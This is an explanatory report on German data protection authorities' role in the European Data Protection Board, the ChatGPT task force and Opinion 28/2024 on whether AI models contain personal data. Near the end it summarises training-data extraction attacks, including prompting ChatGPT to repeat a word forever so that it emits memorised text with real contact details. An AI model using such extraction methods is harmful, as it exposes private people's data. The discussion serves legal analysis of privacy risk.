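# German data protection authorities in the European Data Protection Board: the ChatGPT task force and the opinion on AI models

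## How German authorities are represented in the European Data Protection Board

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the European Union's law on personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Each member state enforces it through one or more supervisory authorities, independent public bodies that handle complaints, inspect companies and can impose fines. The GDPR also created the European Data Protection Board (EDPB; EDSA in German) to help these authorities apply the law consistently. National authorities sit on the Board with the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. They agree on guidelines and opinions, and in some disputes they can make decisions that bind a national authority.

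Two of the Board's texts, the May 2024 report of its ChatGPT task force and Opinion 28/2024 on AI models from December 2024, deal with the technology behind AI chatbots. Germany has one vote in the Board, like every other member state, but it has many data protection authorities. The Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI), in Bonn, supervises federal bodies. The only companies it supervises are those in telecommunications and post (Cornelißen, 2026, *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln*). Authorities in the 16 states supervise nearly all other businesses, so a company that builds a chatbot in Hamburg answers to Hamburg's commissioner. Bavaria has two authorities, one for public bodies and one for companies.

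The federal and state authorities meet in the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), where they publish joint papers and try to agree on how to interpret the law. The BfDI and the Hessian commissioner (HBDI) jointly chair one of its specialised working groups, on health research data, according to the BfDI's annual activity report, *Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit 2024*. The DSK has little basis in statute. In *10 Vorschläge zur Modernisierung der Datenschutzaufsicht* (2026), the HBDI describes the DSK's work as mostly informal and argues that this limits what the conference can do.

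Under its rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung DSK* (2021), the Datenschutzkonferenz seeks agreement. If that fails, a simple majority of the votes cast decides, and the outvoted members "should" accept the result. Formal resolutions normally need at least 12 votes. For EU business, however, sections 17 to 19 of the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) set out the procedure.

### From 17 votes to one

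Section 17 makes the BfDI Germany's "joint representative" on the Board. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, elects the head of a state authority as deputy. The deputy serves for five years, can be re-elected, and leaves the post early if they stop heading a state authority, according to the text that the Dresden firm DATUREX reprints as *§ 17 BDSG*.

The state deputy stands in when the BfDI cannot attend, and can also demand that the BfDI hand over both the negotiations and the vote in some matters. The deputy can do this where only the states may legislate, as on schools, or where the matter concerns the organisation or procedure of state authorities. Whether companies may train AI models on personal data would not normally be such a matter. State authorities supervise those companies, but under the GDPR and federal law. The BfDI therefore usually casts the vote in this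 field, although the states do most of the enforcement.

Section 18 requires the German authorities to inform one another and give each other an early chance to comment before they take a view to the Board, the European Commission or another country's authority. The aim is a common position, on which their representative then negotiates. Churches and broadcasters have their own data protection authorities. The federal and state authorities must involve these specific authorities in matters that affect them, but they have no vote. The LfD Niedersachsen's *Beschluss zur Beteiligung der spezifischen Aufsichtsbehörden* (2019) limits the duty to involve them to EU matters and lists when an authority counts as affected, for instance when it leads a cross-border case.

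If the authorities cannot agree, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The lead authority proposes a common position. Under section 19 this is the authority of the state in which the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) has its main or only establishment in the EU. For companies under federal supervision it is the BfDI. If the authorities disagree about who leads, they use the procedure of section 18 to settle that as well.
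2. If there is no lead authority, the BfDI and the state deputy draw up a proposal together.
3. If those two disagree, the deputy decides on the proposal in the state matters described above, and the BfDI decides in all others.
4. The proposal becomes the basis for negotiation unless the authorities replace it by simple majority. The federation and each state have one vote, which makes 17, and abstentions do not count. Bavaria's two authorities share one vote.

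It matters a great deal who makes the proposal. Suppose the Board is drafting an opinion, and the German authorities disagree about whether a company that buys a finished language model must check how the maker obtained the training data. The maker has no establishment in Germany, so there is no German lead authority. The state deputy wants a check in every case, while the BfDI wants one only if there are signs that the maker broke the law. Since this is not a matter for state legislation, the BfDI's version becomes the proposal.

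The deputy's supporters then put the stricter version to a vote. Eight states vote for it, the BfDI and five states vote against, and three states abstain. The stricter version wins 8 to 6, although eight is fewer than half of the 17 authorities. The BfDI must now argue in Brussels for a position it opposed at home. If one of the eight states had voted against the stricter version instead, the result would have been 7 to 7, and the BfDI's version would have stood because there was no majority to replace it.

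The BfDI and the deputy decide together how to negotiate within the common position. If they disagree on this, the BfDI's vote is decisive, except in state matters, where the deputy's is. *Europäischer Datenschutzausschuss EDSA/EDPB*, a page of the online Datenschutzarchiv, describes this rule and the Board's working method. The members send specialists to expert subgroups, which draft texts and pass them to the plenary, where the members vote. Staff of the BfDI and of state authorities share the German places in these subgroups, so a state official can work on a text long before the BfDI votes on it.

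### Who held the seat

Ulrich Kelber was BfDI from January 2019 to July 2024, including at the time of the ChatGPT report. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider took office on 3 September 2024, three and a half months before the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024. Thomas Petri, the Bavarian commissioner, was the state deputy at the time of both the report and the opinion. The Bundesrat elected him on 25 June 2021, according to its *Wahl eines Stellvertreters für den gemeinsamen Vertreter im Europäischen Datenschutzausschuss* (2021). Petri's authority, the Bayerische Landesbeauftragte für den Datenschutz, supervises only public bodies, but in its press release *Datenschutz aus deutschen Ländern in Europa* (2021), he promised to bring the states' experience to the Board, above all from the private sector, which state authorities supervise.

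Both posts have since come up for renewal. On 25 June 2026 the Bundestag, the federal parliament, elected the law professor Moritz Hennemann as BfDI, the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) reported that day. Hennemann took over in late September from Specht-Riemenschneider, who gave up the office for health reasons, according to Dachwitz (2026), in *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen*. Petri's five-year term ended in June 2026, and it is unclear who has been deputy since then. A period without an elected deputy would have a precedent, since the Bundesrat took three years to elect its first one. The Datenschutzarchiv's page lists the Hamburg commissioner, Johannes Caspar, in the role for that time.

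When the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024, Specht-Riemenschneider held the German vote, and section 18 obliged both her and Petri to follow any common position the German authorities had reached. This does not show that any passage of the Opinion came from a German proposal, or that the authorities needed a vote among themselves. A German view cannot be inferred from the Board's texts either, since a member may have wanted more than the Board agreed on. For example, the BfDI writes in its activity report for 2024 that, in the European Health Data Space, an EU law on the use of health records, lawmakers took up recommendations from the Board and also demands from the BfDI's own office that went further.

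### What the two kinds of text bind authorities to do

The GDPR has no special rule for task force reports. Under Article 70, the Board is to promote cooperation and the exchange of information between authorities, and a task force is one way to do so. Its report sets out what the participating authorities could agree on, and their agreement gives it weight. But each authority keeps its powers and decides its own cases, including the German authorities that had opened inquiries into OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

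An opinion under Article 64(2) has a firmer legal basis. Any supervisory authority, the chair of the Board or the European Commission can request one on a matter of general application or one with effects in more than one member state. Ireland's authority requested Opinion 28/2024. The Board then has eight weeks, which it can extend by six, to adopt the opinion. It does so by a simple majority of its members, so Germany can be outvoted.

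Such an opinion creates no duties for companies. For authorities, the pressure comes from Article 65. If an authority does not follow an opinion in a case of its own, any other authority concerned, or the Commission, can take the matter to the Board. The dispute procedure then has these steps:

- The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and can take a second month if the matter is complex.
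- If it misses that deadline, it decides within two more weeks by simple majority, and the chair's vote breaks a tie.
- Until then, the authorities concerned may not adopt a decision of their own on the matter.
- The Board's decision binds them, and the competent authority must issue its final decision on that basis within a month.

An authority can therefore depart from Opinion 28/2024, but the Board may issue a binding decision against it. If nobody refers the matter to the Board, the departure stands unless a court overturns it.

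The common position binds the people who negotiate in Brussels, but it does not oblige a state authority in Germany to decide its next case in the same way. German authorities disagree in public, for example on whether a trained model contains personal data. The current dispute over reform is partly about closing this gap between the position's effect in Brussels and its effect in Germany.

### The dispute over the structure

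In their Kühlungsborn declaration of November 2016, before the present BDSG existed, the state authorities called for representation in the Board that reflected the states' responsibility for most supervision. The BDSG later gave them a deputy and 16 of the 17 votes, but not Germany's seat on the Board.

Since 2025, the debate has been about whether the state authorities should continue to supervise companies at all. Businesses and their associations had complained for years about the burden of data protection and about state authorities that, in their view, interpreted the rules differently from one another. In their 2025 coalition agreement, the governing parties (the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats) promised to concentrate supervision of the private sector "in the interest of business" and to write the DSK into the BDSG. Dachwitz (2025) reported in *Kommt der Kahlschlag?*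 that by September 2025 the Social Democrats and the state authorities had put forward their own proposals, while the CDU/CSU had not disclosed its plans.

Almost everyone now accepts that the DSK should have a legal basis. The dispute is whether binding cooperation between authorities is enough to ensure a uniform interpretation of the law or whether a single authority is needed. The HBDI holds that binding coordination can achieve uniformity and keep the advantages of supervision close to the companies. Hennemann leans towards a single authority and has called a merger at the BfDI expedient, provided that it comes with more staff.

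The states turned their view into a bill. Hamburg moved it, as the Hamburger Senat's *Abstimmverhalten des Landes Hamburg in der 1067. Sitzung des Bundesrates* (2026) shows, and the Bundesrat adopted it on 10 July 2026. The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes (BDSG)* (2026) would make three main changes:

- **The DSK becomes a statutory body.** Its decisions would bind its members towards one another, but would give companies and citizens no rights that they could enforce in court. The Bundesrat has questions of principle in mind, including how to assess new technologies.
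- **One authority's assessment counts for all.** If the competent authority has examined a system, its findings bind the others when another controller uses the same system without substantial changes.
- **Corporate groups and research projects can ask for a single authority.** For a group, this would be the authority in the state where the member with the highest domestic turnover has its seat.

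A new section 18 would change how the German authorities decide their vote in the Board. They would still look for agreement in the procedures of Articles 63 to 66 GDPR, which include opinions such as 28/2024. If they found none, the DSK would decide by simple majority, again with one vote for each state and one for the federation. The Bundesrat argues that this is simpler than the present stages and would make the German authorities better able to act on controversial questions. Section 17 would stay as it is, so the BfDI would keep the seat.

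The BfDI would nevertheless lose some influence. Under the present law, a proposal stands unless a majority replaces it, and outside state matters the BfDI can often determine that proposal. The bill abolishes this step, so a 7 to 7 vote in the invented case above would leave Germany without a position unless the DSK's rules of procedure provided for ties. The bill also drops the present rule on who decides negotiating tactics. Its drafters deliberately left such details to the DSK.

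The bill went to the Bundestag on 26 August 2026, together with the federal government's response. The government welcomed the aim of more uniform interpretation but raised two legal objections. First, EU law guarantees every data protection authority complete independence, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to follow a majority of other authorities. Second, the German constitution restricts "mixed administration", in which federal and state bodies decide together, making it unclear who is responsible. The government gave more weight to the second objection and announced a proposal of its own.

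The cabinet adopted that proposal on 2 December 2026 in a two-page paper of key points. It would move supervision of business "as completely as possible" to the BfDI. The states would still supervise their own public bodies and the non-commercial sphere, such as clubs. According to Cornelißen, the Bundestag would elect a president of the enlarged authority and the Bundesrat a vice-president, and the DSK would be written into the BDSG and get an office at the BfDI. The government relies on its power to legislate on economic matters and holds that it does not need the Bundesrat's consent.

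The state authorities responded at once. They call the plan legally untenable and expensive, and they expect considerable legal uncertainty during the changeover. The LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Landesdatenschutzaufsichten kritisieren Eckpunktepapier der Bundesregierung* (2026) describes the Bundesrat's bill as the better route. Their point about cost is hard to judge because the estimates differ so widely. State authorities have said that the BfDI would have to grow from 430 posts to about 900, while Specht-Riemenschneider spoke of an increase between the high double digits and the low hundreds. Dachwitz's *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten* (2026) notes that the government gives no figure and makes the whole plan subject to funding. It adds that too small a staff would weaken supervision, since the existing authorities already struggle to do more than handle the complaints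 they receive.

The key points that Cornelißen lists include no new rule for the vote in the EDPB. If section 18 stayed as it is, 16 states that no longer supervised companies could outvote, on a question such as AI training, the one authority that did. A draft law would have to settle this, and the cabinet has not yet adopted one. By early December 2026, the Bundesrat's bill had not become law either. The federation and the states have agreed to complete the reform by the end of 2027, and a spokesperson for the BfDI considers a transfer of tasks feasible from 2028.

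## The ChatGPT task force and its report of May 2024

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Four months later, the Italian data protection authority barred the company from processing the data of people in Italy through the service. The TLfDI's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release from Thuringia's data protection commissioner, describes Italy's authority as the first in Europe to do so. ChatGPT returned to Italy in April 2023, according to the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question in the Bundestag. The Journal (2023) reported that by then the French authority had opened a formal procedure after five complaints, and the Spanish authority had opened an inquiry. Digital Watch's *European Data Protection Board launches Task Force on ChatGPT* records that on 13 April the EDPB announced a task force in which the authorities could share information about possible enforcement.

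Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment normally leads cross-border cases involving that company. HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023* (2024), the Hamburg commissioner's annual report, gives the example of Facebook, whose lead authority is the Irish one. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU until 15 February 2024, so until then each authority could investigate ChatGPT for itself, and two of them could have reached opposite results about the same product. OpenAI's new Irish establishment then made Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) the lead authority, but the earlier national investigations stayed open, according to *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a summary of the report by the Irish law firm William Fry.

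The Board specified the task force's mandate on 16 January 2024. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) lists three tasks:

- to exchange information about the authorities' dealings with OpenAI and their enforcement work;
- to help them coordinate what they tell the public about it;
- to identify quickly the issues on which they needed a common approach.

The mandate did not include a ruling on whether ChatGPT complied with the GDPR. According to the minutes of the Datenschutzkonferenz's *1. Zwischenkonferenz 2024* (2024), the BfDI told the other German authorities eight days after the plenary that the results were due by the end of March. The task force finished its report on 23 May, and the EDPB published it the next day.

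### What the German authorities asked OpenAI

In Germany, the state data protection authorities were responsible for the case. When members of the Bundestag asked in 2023 whether the federal government could block ChatGPT as Italy had done, the government replied that the independent data protection authorities would decide on any measures.

The states coordinated their inquiries through the DSK. Thuringia's commissioner at the time, Lutz Hasse, announced on 14 April 2023 that the authorities would collect information from OpenAI and then evaluate it together. Hasse wanted to know who stored the data of users and third parties, for what purpose and for how long. He declined to give a legal assessment until OpenAI had explained where its data came from, how its algorithms worked and whether it passed data to third parties with commercial interests.

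Five days later Schleswig-Holstein's authority published the questionnaire. Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate were among the authorities that sent it, according to DataGuidance's *Schleswig-Holstein*, and OpenAI had until 11 June to answer.

The answers raised new questions. Dieter Kugelmann, the commissioner of Rhineland-Palatinate and head of the DSK's own AI task force, drafted a second questionnaire, which several authorities sent to OpenAI that autumn, according to Loschelder's *Datenschutzbehörden nehmen ChatGPT gründlich unter die Lupe* (2023). Rhineland-Palatinate's version had 79 questions. IAPP's *German state DPA issues questionnaire to OpenAI* (2023) reports that it focused particularly on data that the GDPR specially protects, such as information about race, religion and health. Hesse announced its second request on 24 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

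Stirböck (2024), in *ChatGPT und Datenschutz*, a question to the Hessian government from a Free Democrat in the state parliament, lists the headings of Hesse's two requests:

- principles of data processing
- lawfulness
- transparency and the rights of the people concerned
- security, and data protection by design and by default
- data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires for especially risky processing
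- protection of children and young people
- transfers of data outside the EU
- use of ChatGPT by other services or companies

According to the law firm activeMind.legal, the EDPB's task force also drafted a questionnaire so that authorities could coordinate their approach to OpenAI. It is annexed to the report. The first German questionnaire was public six days after the EDPB announced the task force, so it probably did not come from the task force. Any overlap between the two questionnaires would be weak evidence of German influence, because any authority applying the GDPR will ask about the legal basis, transparency and people's rights.

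The German questions covered more topics than the task force's later report. The report has no section on children, data transfers outside the EU, impact assessments or companies that build on ChatGPT. It does have sections on fairness and accuracy, which have no headings of their own in Hesse's list. The list's first heading may have covered them, since the GDPR counts both among its principles of data processing.

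It is less clear who represented Germany in the task force. William Fry describes it as made up of every EU supervisory authority. The BfDI reported on the task force's work at a DSK meeting in January 2024, and Rhineland-Palatinate did so in March 2025. The minutes do not list the task force's German members or attribute any passage of the report to a German authority.

### The preliminary views

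The task force divided the processing into five stages, which the Irish law firm Philip Lee sets out in its summary:

1. OpenAI collects training data, by web scraping (the automated copying of text from websites) or from existing datasets.
2. It prepares the data, for instance by filtering them.
3. It trains the model.
4. Users enter prompts and ChatGPT produces output.
5. OpenAI uses the prompts for further training.

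The first three stages affect many people who have never used ChatGPT. Their data is in the training set because they or someone else once posted it on a website. Unlike users, they have no account settings to change. This is why the legal basis for scraping is the hardest part of the case.

OpenAI relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis, both for scraping and for training on prompts, as Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report* notes. The authorities did not rule this out, but they said OpenAI's interests must be carefully weighed against those of the people concerned, including their reasonable expectations, and that safeguards play an important part in this assessment. OpenAI could set precise criteria for what it collects and exclude certain categories of data, or certain sources such as public social media profiles. It should also have measures to delete or anonymise scraped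 personal data before training, according to the passage quoted in The Data Brief, a newsletter from the barristers' chambers 5 Essex. This last point is the most demanding, since names and personal details appear throughout ordinary web text. The task force did not say how complete the removal would have to be, but OpenAI must prove that its measures work.

Article 9 GDPR prohibits processing data on health, religion, political opinions and some other matters unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The task force held that public availability is not enough and that the controller must establish that the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. If a local newspaper reports that a councillor has cancer, anyone can read it, but the councillor may never have wanted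 it known, and a scraper cannot determine this from the page.

The authorities acknowledged that a case-by-case check is hardly possible when a company collects data on this scale, and suggested automatic filters for sensitive data instead. This is practical but leaves a legal gap, because filters miss some sensitive data and the report does not explain which exception would cover what remains.

Under the principle of fairness, OpenAI may not transfer its own risks to users. For example, it could not use a clause in its terms to make users responsible for the personal data they type in and blame them for any resulting breach. People will sooner or later enter personal data into a chatbot offered to the public. If these data end up in the model and reach other users, OpenAI remains responsible, even if its terms prohibited such input.

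The GDPR normally requires a controller to inform people when it obtains their data from another source. The task force accepted that informing each person is "usually not practicable or possible" when data is scraped (quoted in Verdict, 2024). The GDPR has an exception for such cases, but the controller must meet its conditions. OpenAI can inform its users because it deals with them directly, and it must tell them clearly that it may use their prompts for training.

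A language model produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so a false statement about a person can read as smoothly as a true one. The task force noted that users are likely to take the output as fact. It wanted controllers to tell users that the text, "although syntactically correct, may be biased or made up", as quoted in GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. The task force considered OpenAI's transparency measures useful for avoiding misunderstandings but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). It also did not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to meet the GDPR's requirements.

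**Rights.** People must be able to exercise their rights easily, including the rights to have their data corrected or erased. The task force observed that OpenAI steers users towards erasure when correction is not technically feasible. GRIP connects this with cases in Poland and Austria and infers that people can stop ChatGPT from repeating a false statement about them but cannot get it corrected. That is enough for some people, but someone whose profession ChatGPT gets wrong may want it to give the right one, which erasure does not achieve.

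### The question the report left open

The task force did not decide whether OpenAI's scraping was lawful. It named the legal basis OpenAI relied on, the test that applies and the safeguards that could help OpenAI meet it, but did not apply the test to what OpenAI had done. Some coverage overstated the findings, such as Verdict's claim that the scraping was "still not compliant" with EU data protection rules.

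Critics objected mainly to this omission. According to GRIP, various national authorities had been waiting for the task force to finish and make recommendations. The omission left them without a common answer, more than a year after Italy's order, to the question on which the training of nearly every large language model depends.

The Board replied in its announcement of the report that the views were preliminary and did not prejudge the analysis each authority would make in its own investigation. PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) reproduces the announcement. The reply is convincing on procedure, since the authorities had not finished establishing the facts, but less convincing as a reason for saying so little about the law. The Board could have explained in general terms when scraping may rest on legitimate interest without finding OpenAI at fault,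 and it gave such general guidance seven months later in Opinion 28/2024.

The German authorities had not settled the matter among themselves either. In September 2024 the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK) discussed a draft position paper on whether companies may lawfully process training data for AI models. Its minutes, *Protokoll zur 3. Zwischenkonferenz 2024* (2024), record that members still had points to clarify and had not agreed on the text.

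### How the proceedings continued

At the same September meeting, Rhineland-Palatinate committed to sending OpenAI further questions and reporting at the next main conference. The authorities would not agree on how to end their proceedings until then.

They did so in March 2025. The Datenschutzkonferenz's press release *Grundrechte wahren* (2025) states that the state authorities that had opened formal proceedings against OpenAI had decided to close them and hand them over to the Irish DPC. They would also give the DPC their extensive findings on ChatGPT as it was in 2023. The press release does not state whether OpenAI had broken the law.

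The minutes of the conference are worded more cautiously. According to the Datenschutzkonferenz (2025), members discussed closing the case because OpenAI now had an establishment in Ireland, and the authorities were still evaluating its latest answers. The only formal result was a unanimous vote to take note of Rhineland-Palatinate's report. A week later, Rhineland-Palatinate told the church and broadcasting authorities that new cases would go to Ireland as well, according to the minutes of that meeting, also published by the Datenschutzkonferenz (2025).

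Two years of questions ended without a published German finding on ChatGPT. The handover is understandable, since the DPC is responsible for the service as it runs today. But the states had examined the 2023 version, from when they were responsible for it, and OpenAI's move to Ireland had not ended those investigations.

Italy's data protection authority decided its own case in December 2024, fining OpenAI €15 million, partly because it found that the company had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI challenged the fine in court, so the decision did not settle whether scraping was lawful, even in Italy.

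German authorities still take part in cases that Ireland leads. As the HmbBfDI explains, people can complain to their local authority, which passes the complaint on and keeps them informed. The local authority also has a say in how the lead authority handles it, and if the two cannot agree, the EDPB decides.

In February 2025 the Board extended the task force's mandate from ChatGPT to AI enforcement in general. At the DSK's March conference, the Rhineland-Palatinate authority reported that the task force now covered generative AI and was dealing with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot had become popular that winter.

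DeepSeek posed the same problem for the authorities as OpenAI had in 2023. Several German authorities wrote to the company and gave it four weeks to name a representative in the EU, as the GDPR requires of many companies without an establishment there. By the March conference, only Baden-Württemberg had received an answer. DeepSeek argued that the GDPR did not apply to it because its service was not aimed at the European market. The French authority had sent its own questionnaire and received a detailed reply, in which DeepSeek discussed its responsibility for the processing but did not make that argument.

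The DSK also changed how it prepares for such work in Brussels. In March 2025, the Berlin commissioner Meike Kamp, then its chair, told the members that the Board's expert subgroups and drafting teams already shape important decisions. The DSK has since planned regular reports from these groups so that the German authorities can present their positions while a text can still be changed.

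## Whether a trained AI model contains personal data

On 4 September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the Board for an opinion on AI models. It gave as one reason that the national authorities had no harmonised position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out its four questions, which come down to this:

1. Does a finished model trained on personal data always fall outside the definition of personal data?
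2. How can a controller show that legitimate interest is a suitable legal basis for developing a model?
3. How can it show the same for using the model after training?
4. If the developer trained the model unlawfully, does that affect the model's later use?

The Board limited its answers to models trained on personal data. It also left out five parts of the GDPR that can matter for such models: the ban on processing sensitive data, the rules on automated decisions, the compatibility of a new purpose with the original one, impact assessments, and data protection by design. The largest gap is on sensitive data. The Board did cite an EU Court of Justice ruling that when a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate it, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban unless an exception applies. Text scraped from the web will nearly always include sensitive items, but the Board did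 not explain what this means for training.

If a model contains personal data, storing a copy on a server is already processing under the GDPR. Anyone who downloads the model needs a legal basis, and people can ask to have their data erased from the model itself. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR covers only the training, the prompts and the output. Whether a model contains personal data also affects the legal consequences of unlawful training.

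### Hamburg's argument about storage

Seven weeks before the Irish request, the Hamburg commissioner (HmbBfDI) published a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), which argues that a large language model stores no personal data, so merely storing the model is not processing under the GDPR. This argument applies only to the model. A chatbot also has a user interface, filters and often a database or web search, and the GDPR applies to personal data that pass through those.

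Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, fragments that are usually shorter than a word, and turns each into a number. Training then adjusts billions of numerical values, the model's parameters or weights, until they reflect which tokens tend to follow which in a given context. The commissioner gives the example "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied). The model has no entry for her name, only the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". "Mü" can lead to "ller", but also to "he", which makes *Mühe*, German for "effort". The commissioner therefore argues that the weights capture patterns of the language and nothing about Mia Müller.

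The legal argument depends on the words "relating to" in the GDPR's definition of personal data. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, and the HmbBfDI finds that each of them serves to link information to a particular person or to something that belongs to one, whereas a token does not. The commissioner also rejects a comparison with encryption, because a key restores an encrypted text completely and no key turns a model's weights back into its training data. Denmark's authority had reached the same conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

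This would be convenient for companies, because they could keep a downloaded model on their own servers without a legal basis for storing it. If a company's chatbot spread a falsehood about someone, that person could demand correction of the output, but not of the model. The commissioner nevertheless wants companies to guard against attacks that extract training data.

The argument is weak where it moves from the single token to the whole model. Individual letters on a newspaper page carry no information about anyone, but the page does. Whether a model contains personal data depends on whether its weights together make it likely to output a particular sentence about a particular person, which an example with four fragments cannot show.

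### The other German authorities

Other authorities took a different view, as datenrecht.ch noted in its summary of the Hamburg paper. The DSK's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024), guidance of 6 May for organisations that want to use AI, states that suppressing an output with a filter does not generally count as erasure, because the data behind that output could still be available to the model in a form that can be linked to a person. The DSK therefore accepted that a model may contain personal data, but did not argue the point at length.

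Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority updated its paper on legal bases in October 2024. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the authority holds in this paper that numbers used to code and display data can also identify a person. The provider of an AI system must therefore assess whether third parties can obtain personal data as output.

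The federal commissioner took the same view. In July 2025 the BfDI (2025) stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data, both verbatim and in substance. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* quotes it as saying that complete anonymisation of AI models is "generally not reliably possible" because of the amount of training data. These statements came after the Opinion, so they do not show what the BfDI argued when the Board negotiated it.

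### The Board's test for an anonymous model

The Board answered no to Ireland's first question. Even when a model is not designed to output personal data, information from the training set may remain "absorbed" in its parameters as mathematical objects. These objects can differ from the original data and still let someone recover the information. The Board therefore does not treat the encoding as decisive, and an authority has to examine each model individually.

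Some cases are easy. If a developer fine-tunes a model on recordings of a person's voice so that it can imitate them, the model is not anonymous. The same goes for a model built to answer questions about people with personal data from its training set. Any other model has to meet two conditions, and both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person whose data went into the training:

- that someone extracts the personal data directly from the model, with little or no use of queries;
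- that someone obtains them through queries, on purpose or by accident.

An "insignificant" likelihood can be above zero, but the Board gives no figure. A low average across people is not enough. A model that reveals one person's home address does not count as anonymous, even if it reveals nothing about 999,999 others.

An authority judges both likelihoods by considering the means that the controller or another person is "reasonably likely" to use, a phrase from recital 26 of the GDPR. Relevant factors include the training data and method, the context in which the developer releases the model, any additional information that would help to identify people, the cost and time needed to obtain that information, and the state of technology. The authority must also consider outsiders who obtain the model without permission. Output filters can lower the risk that queries reveal personal data, but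 they do not stop someone who has the weights from extracting it.

To support its claim that a model is anonymous, the controller can show that it excluded unsuitable sources, filtered out irrelevant personal data before training, and chose training methods that make people harder to identify. One such method is differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise so that no single person's data can change the result by much. The controller can also test its model by attacking it, for example with a membership inference test, which tries to determine whether a particular person's data were in the training set. The Board accepts a passed test only as evidence that the model resists the attacks the tester tried.

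The controller has to document all this, including who tested the model, how, and with what result. The Board also wants to see the ratio of training data to parameters, since a model with many parameters and little data has more capacity to retain individual examples. If the documents do not let the authority confirm that the measures worked, it can find that the controller has breached its duty of accountability under Article 5(2) GDPR. Such a finding does not prove that the model contains personal data, but it puts the burden of proof on the controller. In *KI und Datenschutz Teil III*, the lawyer Schulz (2025) contrasts this with Hamburg, where the commissioner wanted the authority to have solid proof that personal data are present.

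### The same model inside a company and in public

The Board says that an authority may reach different conclusions about an internal model and a public one. For example, a hypothetical housing company trains a small language model on 400,000 letters from tenants to help its staff draft replies. The letters mention rent arrears, illnesses and quarrels with neighbours. Two hundred employees use the model through an internal page with an output filter, and only two administrators can access the file containing its weights.

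The authority may accept less testing than for a public model, because few people could attack this one and the company can log what they type. But the employees know many of the tenants, and the company still has the original letters. An employee who sees a fragment about a burst pipe and a divorce can look up whose letter it came from. The HmbBfDI regards the need to compare output with the training data as a major obstacle to extraction, but that obstacle does not exist inside this company. Restricted access supports the claim that the model is anonymous, but the company would still have to show that the model does not output text from the letters.

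Now the company publishes the weights so that other landlords can use the model. Anyone can copy the file, run it without the filter and send it millions of prompts that nobody logs. A neighbour who knows how one of the letters began can ask the model to continue it. If someone invents a better attack next year, the company cannot recall the copies. Tests that were sufficient for 200 employees are no longer sufficient, and unless the company trained the model with strong protection from the start, its claim of anonymity would probably fail. Such a claim covers a model in a certain setting, and the company has to examine it again when the setting changes.

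### What a successful extraction proves

The HmbBfDI knew of attacks that had made models reproduce training data, but doubted that they prove the models store that data in the legal sense. A model's output can match its training data by coincidence. Attacks also take expertise and money, which may make the effort disproportionate, and breaking through technical safeguards may be a crime under German law. Disproportionate or illegal means do not normally count when deciding whether data is personal.

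The best-known attack is in a study that the Board cites, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. They asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it produced other text instead, some of it from the training data. To find out how much, they searched for matching passages in about nine terabytes of web text. Queries costing $200 produced more than 10,000 distinct passages that matched word for word, and some contained real people's contact details.

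The commissioner replies that the $200 paid only for the queries, not for the researchers' skill, their working time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. That is a fair point about the cost of the study, but it is less convincing about the cost of doing harm. Someone who obtains a phone number can call it without having to prove, as a researcher must, where it came from.

A 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, better answers the objection about coincidence. They gave models 50 tokens from a book and used the models' probabilities to calculate how likely each was to continue with exactly the next 50. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, the likelihood was above one half for 42% of the first Harry Potter book. To reach one half, a model must give each correct token a probability of about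 98.6% on average (0.986^50 ≈ 0.5), which is too high for general patterns of English to explain. However, the results varied greatly between books and models, and far less of most books could be extracted.

Neither study shows how often a model retains facts about an ordinary person. Many copies of Harry Potter are on the web, while a private person's address may appear only once. The studies do refute the general claim that weights cannot hold a text because they consist of probabilities. The Board's case-by-case approach fits this evidence better than a rule that models are always or never anonymous.

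A German court has meanwhile ruled on memorised text in a copyright case. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT reproduced when given simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in GEMA's favour. The case note *München I* describes the result as unlawful reproduction, both through memorisation in the language model and through its output. The court held that a model can contain lyrics even if they exist there only as probabilities. It was enough that people could make them perceptible again by technical means.

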